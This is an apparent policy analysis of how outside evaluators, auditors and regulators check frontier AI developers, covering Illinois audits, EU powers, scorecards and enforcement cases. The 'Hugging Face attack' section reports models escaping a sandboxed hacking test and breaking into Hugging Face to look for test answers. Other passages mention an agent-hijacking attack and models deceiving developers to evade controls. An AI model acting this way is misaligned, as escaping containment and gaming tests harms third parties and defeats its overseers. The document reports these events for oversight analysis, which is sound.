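Reviewers of a developer's reasoning need less computing power but more documents. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. It asked METR and other outside experts to review this method, and listed in the model card which of their recommendations it adopted and which it rejected. Readers learn much more from such a list than from a statement that experts reviewed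 the work, because they can judge whether the rejections were reasonable.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage, in October 2025. It agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. The two organisations disagreed about what the existing evidence implied, so more tests could not have replaced this review.

Testing can't reveal some important facts, such as whether a developer trained a model in a way that would make its written reasoning misleading. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it therefore asked OpenAI to confirm a list of facts about the model and its training. METR's report disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication, a condition METR had not accepted for its other published reports. Readers could not tell whether the approval had changed anything important. METR does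 not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits, so a developer's influence over METR comes mainly from control over access.

### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements are voluntary, but they have produced useful results. In 2025, CAISI's staff combined two previously unknown software flaws with a trick for hijacking ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. The attack worked about half the time and let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate them on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

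The executive order of June 2026 does not make this testing compulsory (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), so a developer can still legally refuse it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, also depends on developers' cooperation. Developers have sometimes given it generous access, including to versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards off. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it does not need developers' business. Government testers can also use classified information about weapons or known attackers, which a private evaluator could not easily get. But if the institute published a very critical report, the developer could give it less time with the next model. That possibility may make government testers more cautious, even if no developer ever mentions it.

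The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. It receives the confidential Model Reports from signatories of the Code of Practice, so it can review developers' reasoning. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, of which the office is part, can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can face a fine. But these powers are only four months old, and because the Model Reports are confidential, outsiders will find it hard to judge how carefully the office reads them.

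The EU Code also requires signatories to use independent external evaluators before release, with two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need them if its model counts as at least as safe as a suitable reference model. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a reasonable search.

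The second exception is understandable, because a shortage of evaluators could otherwise block a release. But it gives a developer little reason to help end the shortage. A company could offer poor pay, short notice and strict confidentiality terms, receive no suitable applications and truthfully report that its search had failed. The AI Office should therefore look at the terms of the offer as well as the length of the search.

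After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. This may be more valuable than the requirement before release, because the evaluators would no longer face a launch deadline.

### Why California and New York dropped their audits

None of the checks described so far would show whether a developer had followed its own rules. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring an audit for this purpose but dropped the idea, in New York after fierce opposition.

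On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the new version of SB 53 as building on the "trust, but verify" approach of the governor's experts. That version would have required large developers to commission yearly independent audits from 2030, but the requirement was gone by September. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

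Wiener also had reason to compromise after the governor vetoed SB 1047. The audits would not start for more than four years, so they were probably easier to give up than the safety frameworks and incident reports, which would apply from January 2026.

There was also a practical case against the audits, since there was no agreed way to audit a frontier developer's safety and very few firms could have done it. But this argument is partly circular, because firms have little reason to train AI auditors until developers have to hire them. The long delay in the California bill was a sensible answer to this, and Illinois has used a shorter delay.

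The politics were very different in Illinois. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that the bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with the backing of AI companies. By then the leading developers were already complying with California's law, so an audit added less work than it would have in 2025. The audit's content may also explain why they could accept it.

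### The Illinois audit

SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer must also have its safety framework in place by 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will be examining rules that have only just become binding in Illinois. The law sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or even 2029.

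The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. A traditional audit firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. The developer chooses the auditor, and the Illinois General Assembly's text does not require the state to approve the choice.

Under the independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so the auditor may not own shares in the developer. The developer also may not make any part of the auditor's fee depend on the result, for example by offering a bonus for a clean report.

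A less obvious danger is that the auditor may be lenient because it wants the developer to hire it again next year. It may also hope to sell the developer other services, such as security advice, and the law does not clearly forbid such sales. American financial auditing had the same weakness. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. Congress then banned auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to the same client and required the lead partner to change every five years. Illinois has no equivalent rule on rotation, but it does require the auditor's report to disclose how the firm manages conflicts of interest and any conflicts its staff have, which should expose some of the problem.

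The auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of what the developer publishes and any other materials reasonably necessary for its work. The developer may forbid copies and notes to protect trade secrets and the details of dangerous tests. But an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a test plan from March with a results file from September, so banning both could make the audit considerably worse. Letting the auditor keep notes on a locked computer at the developer's premises would avoid most of this problem.

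The report must contain:

- a statement on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given named senior staff the authority to carry out the rules
- the people who worked on the audit, and how the auditor handled conflicts of interest
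- the methods used and the kinds of information examined
- the signature of the lead auditor, who certifies the results

Suppose a company's framework promises that it will test every new model without safeguards, and the company does so for four of its five models. The auditor would have to decide whether this is substantial compliance and whether the missing test was a material deviation. The law defines neither term. One auditor might consider the missing test a minor lapse if the fifth model was small, while another might consider it the main finding of the year.

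The auditor mostly checks whether the company kept its own promises. The law requires a developer to comply with its published framework, so an auditor would catch a company that ignored its own strict threshold but would pass a company that kept to a lenient one. The auditor does not have to test the model or say whether its risks are acceptable.

The audit's scope may also be narrower than some summaries suggest. In the Senate's text, the audit covers only the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements, whereas *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Latham & Watkins describe it as covering compliance with the act's obligations. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor might not have to check whether the company had reported every incident to the state. The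 auditor could still examine how the company handles incidents, because the company's framework must describe this.

The redacted report that the developer must publish within 30 days also goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. If the state obtains an unredacted copy or the auditor's notes, Illinois exempts them from public-records requests. The public will therefore see the auditor's main conclusion but perhaps little of the evidence.

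Illinois can let developers comply with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, but only if the federal version also requires independent audits that are at least as strict. The voluntary review under the June executive order would not meet that condition.

### Few auditors, no standard and little time

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In financial auditing, this phrase refers to a detailed set of rules that American accountants have developed over decades. No comparable set exists for the safety of frontier models. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), an opinion column, argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

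An accountant checking a company's sales can compare invoices with payments and follow rules about how many to sample. AI auditors have no agreed rules for how many transcripts to read, or for what counts as keeping a promise to test "thoroughly". Two competent auditors could examine the same developer and reach different conclusions, and readers would not know whether each conclusion reflected the company or the auditor's method.

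Latham & Watkins expects the law's requirements to reduce the number of qualified auditors considerably at first. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Many people with the right technical knowledge have worked for a frontier developer, and some presumably still own shares in it. The firm suggests that companies with experience in cybersecurity audits could develop the missing expertise by 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the legal deadline, which would also give auditors some practice.

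California may help create some of this expertise. Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks* reports that Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of the potential safety risks of AI systems. If assessors gain experience under that law, some may later be able to carry out the Illinois audits. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) notes that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Demand for auditors could therefore soon grow well beyond Illinois.

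For evaluators who test models, time is often the bigger problem. METR had Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, and SecureBio had to give OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 within four days. The EU Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. An evaluator with half that time can run standard tests but has little chance to investigate a surprising result or develop better instructions for the model. It may underestimate what the model can do, for the same reasons a rushed internal team would.

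Longer access would delay some releases, though not necessarily by the full length of the test. A developer could give evaluators a late snapshot while it finishes training, then let them repeat the most important tests on the final model. Apollo's test of Opus 4 shows that testing an early snapshot can produce a useful warning, though it can't replace testing the version customers will use.

Lawyers' advice could make audits less candid. The law firm Cooley warns developers that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. It recommends that they review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. This is normal legal advice, but if staff send every awkward document through the legal department, the auditor may have trouble finding out what the company knew. The law gives auditors a right to see all "reasonably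 necessary" materials, which will probably lead to disputes about such documents.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside checkers also depend on the developer's staff to explain what a test result means and point out what is missing. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how difficult this can be.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

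The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and even staff who work with an evaluator need limits on what they disclose. The researchers could have broken a real rule while trying to give METR information it needed. Without seeing the messages, the rules and the terms of the agreement with METR, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified.

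The effect on other employees depends only partly on who was right. If staff are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, their safest choice is to disclose less, and the evaluator will not know what it has missed. Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing beforehand which subjects staff may discuss freely with an evaluator, and by naming someone to decide doubtful cases within a day.

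Whistleblower laws may not help much in such a case. The Illinois law will protect employees who report violations, or specific and substantial dangers, to the state or other authorities, but METR is a private organisation. A routine conversation with an evaluator about an ambiguous test result is also very different from reporting a violation. A rule protecting good-faith communication with a developer's appointed evaluators would fill this gap, as long as it still let companies protect sensitive information such as weights and passwords.

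### Proposals for stronger checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company gives them. At each higher level, they get more access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, they would verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. Such checks might be good enough for a treaty between countries that distrust each other.

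Brundage and his co-authors recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The higher levels would need technology and expertise that do not exist yet. Levels would make audit reports easier to interpret, because a company could now call either a two-week review of selected documents or a year of continuous monitoring an "independent audit". The Illinois audit is hard to place on this scale, because the law gives auditors broad access to documents but lets the developer restrict how they use that access.

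A California bill would go further than Illinois by putting evaluators inside companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, AB 1, on 7 December 2026. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises it as an extension of SB 53 with new safety requirements, embedded evaluators and enforcement powers. The state would assign the evaluators to large frontier developers, so the companies would not choose who checks them. The bill would also require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before both internal use and release.

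AB 1 would cover more models and companies than SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, reports that the bill lowers the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. This would raise the number of covered models from three to about eighteen, according to public estimates that CSIS used in May. The bill would also define large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, rather than those with more than $500 million in revenue. This would bring in well-funded start-ups with few sales.

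An embedded evaluator could notice things that a short test or a yearly audit would miss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants for this reason. At an AI company, a resident evaluator might notice that staff had started using an unreleased model more widely, that nobody was reading the transcripts of a test, or that the company had dropped a test shortly before a launch. Such a person might also have found Anthropic's January 2026 break-in earlier, which went undiscovered in the company's records for about seven months.

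The arrangement also has risks. Evaluators who work beside the same people for years may become sympathetic to them, or hope for a job at the company, where pay is likely to be much higher than in government. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce the risk of sympathy, but they would then carry knowledge of one company's methods to its competitors. A waiting period before an evaluator could join a developer would help with the hope of a job, but would discourage some good candidates from becoming evaluators.

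Bauer-Kahan lists two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors of AB 1, and Mowshowitz adds the California Department of Justice and Attorney General Rob Bonta. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bill, but not on behalf of their companies. Mowshowitz strongly supports it but expects legislators to fix technical problems. He also reports that it follows recommendations from the Newsom administration. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) had announced the administration's plans for mandatory standards and oversight on 18 November.

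The text could still change a great deal. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. The audit requirement in SB 53 also had the support of the bill's author, but it was removed within about two months.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for three layers of checking: rigorous internal evaluation, assessment by qualified third parties and government testing for the most serious risks. For models that define the frontier, Microsoft wants the government test to be mandatory before release. It argues that these models may have new capabilities and poorly understood risks, and that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable in such cases.

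Microsoft's proposal would turn CAISI's voluntary work into a legal requirement. Microsoft is not neutral, since it owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells access to other companies' models, but the proposal would also slow down products it earns money from. The hardest part would be deciding which models define the frontier. If officials chose only the strongest model, a rival almost as good would escape the test. Microsoft also wants countries to recognise each other's assessments when their methods are equivalent, which would spare developers from repeating much the same test in Washington, London and Brussels.

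The three proposals would meet different needs. Government testers would measure what a model can do, embedded evaluators would watch how decisions are made inside the company, and auditors would check whether the company had kept its promises. Government tests of every important model would not reveal that a company had ignored its own rules on internal use, and even an excellent audit would not show whether a model could design a dangerous virus.

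Cost is the weakest of the common objections, at least for the largest companies. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois classes as large 1% of its revenue. It would cost the smallest developer that AB 1 classes as large 5% of its research budget, which is harder to dismiss. The demand on scarce experts' time is a more serious problem. A specialist in biological weapons who spends a month repeating a developer's tests has a month less to design better ones. Regulators could save some of this time by letting evaluators repeat only a random sample of the developer's tests, chosen after the developer has submitted its results.

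A stronger objection is that adding checkers means more people know how to defeat a model's safeguards and there are more places from which someone could steal the weights. Testing on the developer's own computers reduces the risk of theft, but it also lets the developer see what the evaluators are trying. For most audits, the checkers need only test plans, results, transcripts and records of decisions, not the weights. A leak of these documents would be embarrassing or commercially harmful but seldom catastrophic.

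The objection about false assurance is harder to answer, because a bad audit could leave the public worse informed than no audit. Suppose one in five developers is seriously breaking its own rules. If auditors catch 60% of these cases and never accuse an innocent developer, a developer with a clean report still has about a 9% chance of being an offender (0.2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.88), well below the original 20%. If weak access or a friendly auditor cuts the detection rate to 10%, that chance is about 18%, so readers learn almost nothing from the report. But both reports might use the same words, and many readers would treat either as proof that the developer was safe.

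Auditors could test their own detection rate. With the agreement of the company's senior management, someone could add a few false entries to the records or remove a few approvals, then see how many of these faults the auditors found. Security firms already do something similar when they stage break-ins without telling the guards. An auditor that found 6 of 10 planted faults could publish that figure with its conclusion and a list of the records it requested but did not receive.

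## Whether developers comply, and what happens if they do not

The Illinois audits are more than a year away, so most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from scorecards, in which researchers grade companies mostly on what they publish. Scorecards are useful for finding gaps in disclosure, but much less so for checking whether a company did what its documents describe.

### Four scorecards

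Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. The team turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in material the companies had published themselves. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

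The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, got 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments. Even OpenAI lost points for how it reported its models' limitations and appropriate uses.

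The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) Eleven companies scored zero, but this doesn't show that they left their weights unprotected. They had promised to guard the weights, not to publish how, and a company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because companies that made neither got full marks.

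*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score was 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which can inflate test results.

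The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall since then probably exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use for the 2024 index but not for the 2025 one.

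The newest scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades conduct as well as disclosure. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, based on public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is worth 4), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) came second and third, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

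The panel judged the three leading companies better at reporting than at testing, giving them B+, B- and B- for sharing information but only C+ each for assessing risks. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of the seven reviewers heads Encode, which lobbies for AI safety laws. The grades may still be right, but another panel might have weighed the evidence differently.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used software instead of experts. Their program searched for public documents on 50 models, and three language models voted on whether each required item was detailed, only mentioned or absent. The whole evaluation cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most other providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps were in deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety. Voting removes some random mistakes, but not those that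 all three models make.

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to December 2024) | Transparency Index (December 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 41 | C |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | Fourth of nine |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not scored |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | F |

xAI shows how far the results can diverge: 14 out of 100 on the Transparency Index, about 80% on the Atlas and an F from the institute. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks to risks and safety tests, which xAI's card for Grok 4.1 covered at some length. The Transparency Index has 34 indicators on data, compute and other inputs, about which xAI published very little. The institute's reviewers also asked whether the tests were good and whether a bad result would change anything. They found no procedure at xAI that connected a crossed threshold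 to a decision about release.

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 35 differ for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any documented step towards a loosely worded promise, whereas the Transparency Index scores companies on whether they disclose specific facts, many of which OpenAI never promised to publish. The White House study is therefore the better guide to whether companies keep their word, although it measures evidence of compliance rather than compliance itself.

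### The questionnaire for the Hiroshima code

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the Reporting Framework for the G7 code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, report to the public, govern themselves, label AI-generated content, fund safety research and serve wider social goals. The first round grew from 19 reports to 25. The OECD revised the framework in 2026.

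Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first batch, along with a large group of Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Several of the participants were small firms that had never trained a frontier model. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how much of the frontier industry follows the code.

The OECD analysed 20 of the responses in September 2025. Companies reported using several methods to assess risk, including red-teaming, and some had begun using AI systems to test other AI systems. Tools for labelling AI-generated content were at an early stage and mostly confined to the largest companies. Governments can use these findings to learn what normal practice looks like, and small companies can use them for ideas.

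Companies' published answers are weak evidence of compliance, because companies answer for themselves and nobody audits what they write. A company could truthfully write that it red-teams its major models, then release its next one without doing so, and the published answer would look the same. Asking each company to list its releases since its last response, with the date of each report, would fix much of this and take little effort.

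### Who can act, and how large the fines are

Binding rules should make developers more likely to comply because someone can demand answers and impose penalties. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so it sets no fine for those that fail to publish the required short report.

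New York allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also relies on civil penalties and enforcement by its attorney general. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Duties apply from | Who enforces them | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
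| California | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | 72 hours |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Attorney general | 72 hours |
| EU | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |

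For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. California's fines could still add up if a court counted many violations, but SB 53 doesn't define a violation, so a missing report might count once, or once for every day or every model. Until a court decides, a company that expects to gain several million dollars from releasing a week early has little financial reason to wait.

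The ban on false statements is probably a more serious threat than the fine suggests. It covers what a large developer says about catastrophic risk and about following its framework. If a court found that a company had misled the public about its safety tests, the finding could help investors or customers in later lawsuits. In the EU, the Commission can also fine a developer for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

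How strict an incident-reporting deadline is depends on when it starts. California counts from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly can report later than one that monitors them well. Even if SB 53 had covered Anthropic's January 2026 break-in, the deadline period would not have started until the company noticed it seven months later.

Staff can shorten that delay if they have somewhere to report problems. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. Other employees who notice a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York relies on its general labour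 law, Illinois has protections in its new act, and the EU AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce a yearly summary of the incident reports it has received, without naming companies. If the first summary contains no incidents, that may mean that nothing serious happened or that the law's definition is too narrow. Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that the definition is too narrow.

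### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The test environment had one connection to the outside, an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in this service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

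KQED concludes that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. The law's main categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a break-in that exposes data is none of these. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than escape. The state would still have had to prove both the deception and the greater risk.

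The EU Code is clearer. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, so OpenAI probably owed the AI Office a report. The Commission could not yet fine anyone in July. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

State officials turned to older laws. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was really isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

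California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Its title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

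Four nonprofit organisations had gone further a few days earlier by filing a lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, which helps explain why the groups sued under the unfair-competition law instead. They may struggle to have their case heard, because a private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property.

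Judging by its title page, the biggest enforcement case against a frontier developer so far therefore appears to rest on laws that any business in California must obey. This is partly reassuring, since the state can still act when its AI law is narrow. But general laws work slowly and after the damage is done, and they don't specify in advance what a safe test environment requires. No penalty under SB 53 or the EU's rules for frontier models had become public by early December 2026.

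### Grok 4: six weeks without a card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and presented it as the most capable model in the world. It published no system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly, one of them calling its approach "reckless". They worked for competitors, and OpenAI itself had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier, but their complaint was accurate.

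xAI's reply came mostly through its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who wrote that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results. Outsiders thus had to take it on trust that the tests existed, that they were any good and that Grok 4 had done acceptably. xAI finally published a model card dated 20 August, 42 days after the release.

It is less clear that xAI had broken a promise. It had never signed the White House commitments, and the Seoul commitments, which it had signed, did not require a report with each release. By not publishing a card, xAI mainly departed from the practice of leading companies and from the Hiroshima code, which it had not agreed to follow. No authority in California could have fined the company for the missing card, because Newsom did not sign SB 53 until September.

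The same release today would probably be a clear violation. By public estimates, Grok 4 is large enough for SB 53 to cover it, so its report would be due by release day. A missing report is about the easiest breach to prove, because the attorney general would need only the release and publication dates and an estimate of compute that holds up in court. xAI seems to have changed its practice before the law took effect, since its card for Grok 4.1 is dated 17 November 2025, the day that model was released. Criticism, the coming law and the EU Code, whose safety chapter xAI had signed that summer, may all have contributed.

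### GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute about one phrase

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It published a system card, but a dispute arose over whether it had followed its own safety framework, as SB 53 requires.

The model was the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment before release. Such safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving its users, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group found no sign that OpenAI had added them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

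OpenAI replied that its framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided for long periods. It said that neither its tests nor its internal experts' judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify it. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it complied with SB 53.

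Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing long tasks unaided. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. This admission is damaging if the framework requires proof that a model is safe, but OpenAI's position is much stronger if the framework requires safeguards only after proof of danger.

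The two relevant parts of SB 53 would treat an honest mistake differently. The ban on misleading statements has a good-faith exception, so OpenAI could defend its public claim of compliance by showing that its reading of the framework was reasonable. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a court that preferred the Midas Project's reading could find a violation even if everyone at OpenAI sincerely believed the company had complied.

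No court has had to decide the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action on the complaint had followed by early December. That leaves other developers without guidance on how strictly California will read their frameworks. A short public decision would have helped them, even if it had cleared OpenAI.

On the public evidence, OpenAI's reading is possible, but it also suits the company. Its weakest point is the timing, because OpenAI published its clarification together with the model that benefited from it. A company that finds an ambiguity in a safety rule can settle it before the model is ready, when nobody knows which reading will be less burdensome.

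### Whether such laws reward vague promises

Suppose one developer promises to release a model only if its safeguards stop 99% of a standard set of attacks, and another promises only "appropriate safeguards". The first developer's new model stops 97% of the attacks and the second's stops 80%. If both release their models, the first has broken its framework and could face a fine, while the second has arguably complied. The developer with the safer model therefore risks a penalty, which gives it a reason to make a less precise promise next time.

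The Codex dispute shows the same incentive, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on the ambiguity of its own wording. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company adopts a plan of its choice, may change it, and must not violate it or lie about it. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change, but the law does not prevent the new version from being weaker.

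There is some evidence that promises have weakened, but less evidence that the laws caused it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Companies cited competition among their reasons, and they would have faced that pressure without SB 53. The reviewers also found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, though often without measurable thresholds. The critics would predict roughly this combination of longer documents and softer commitments, but it could also be an early stage of something better.

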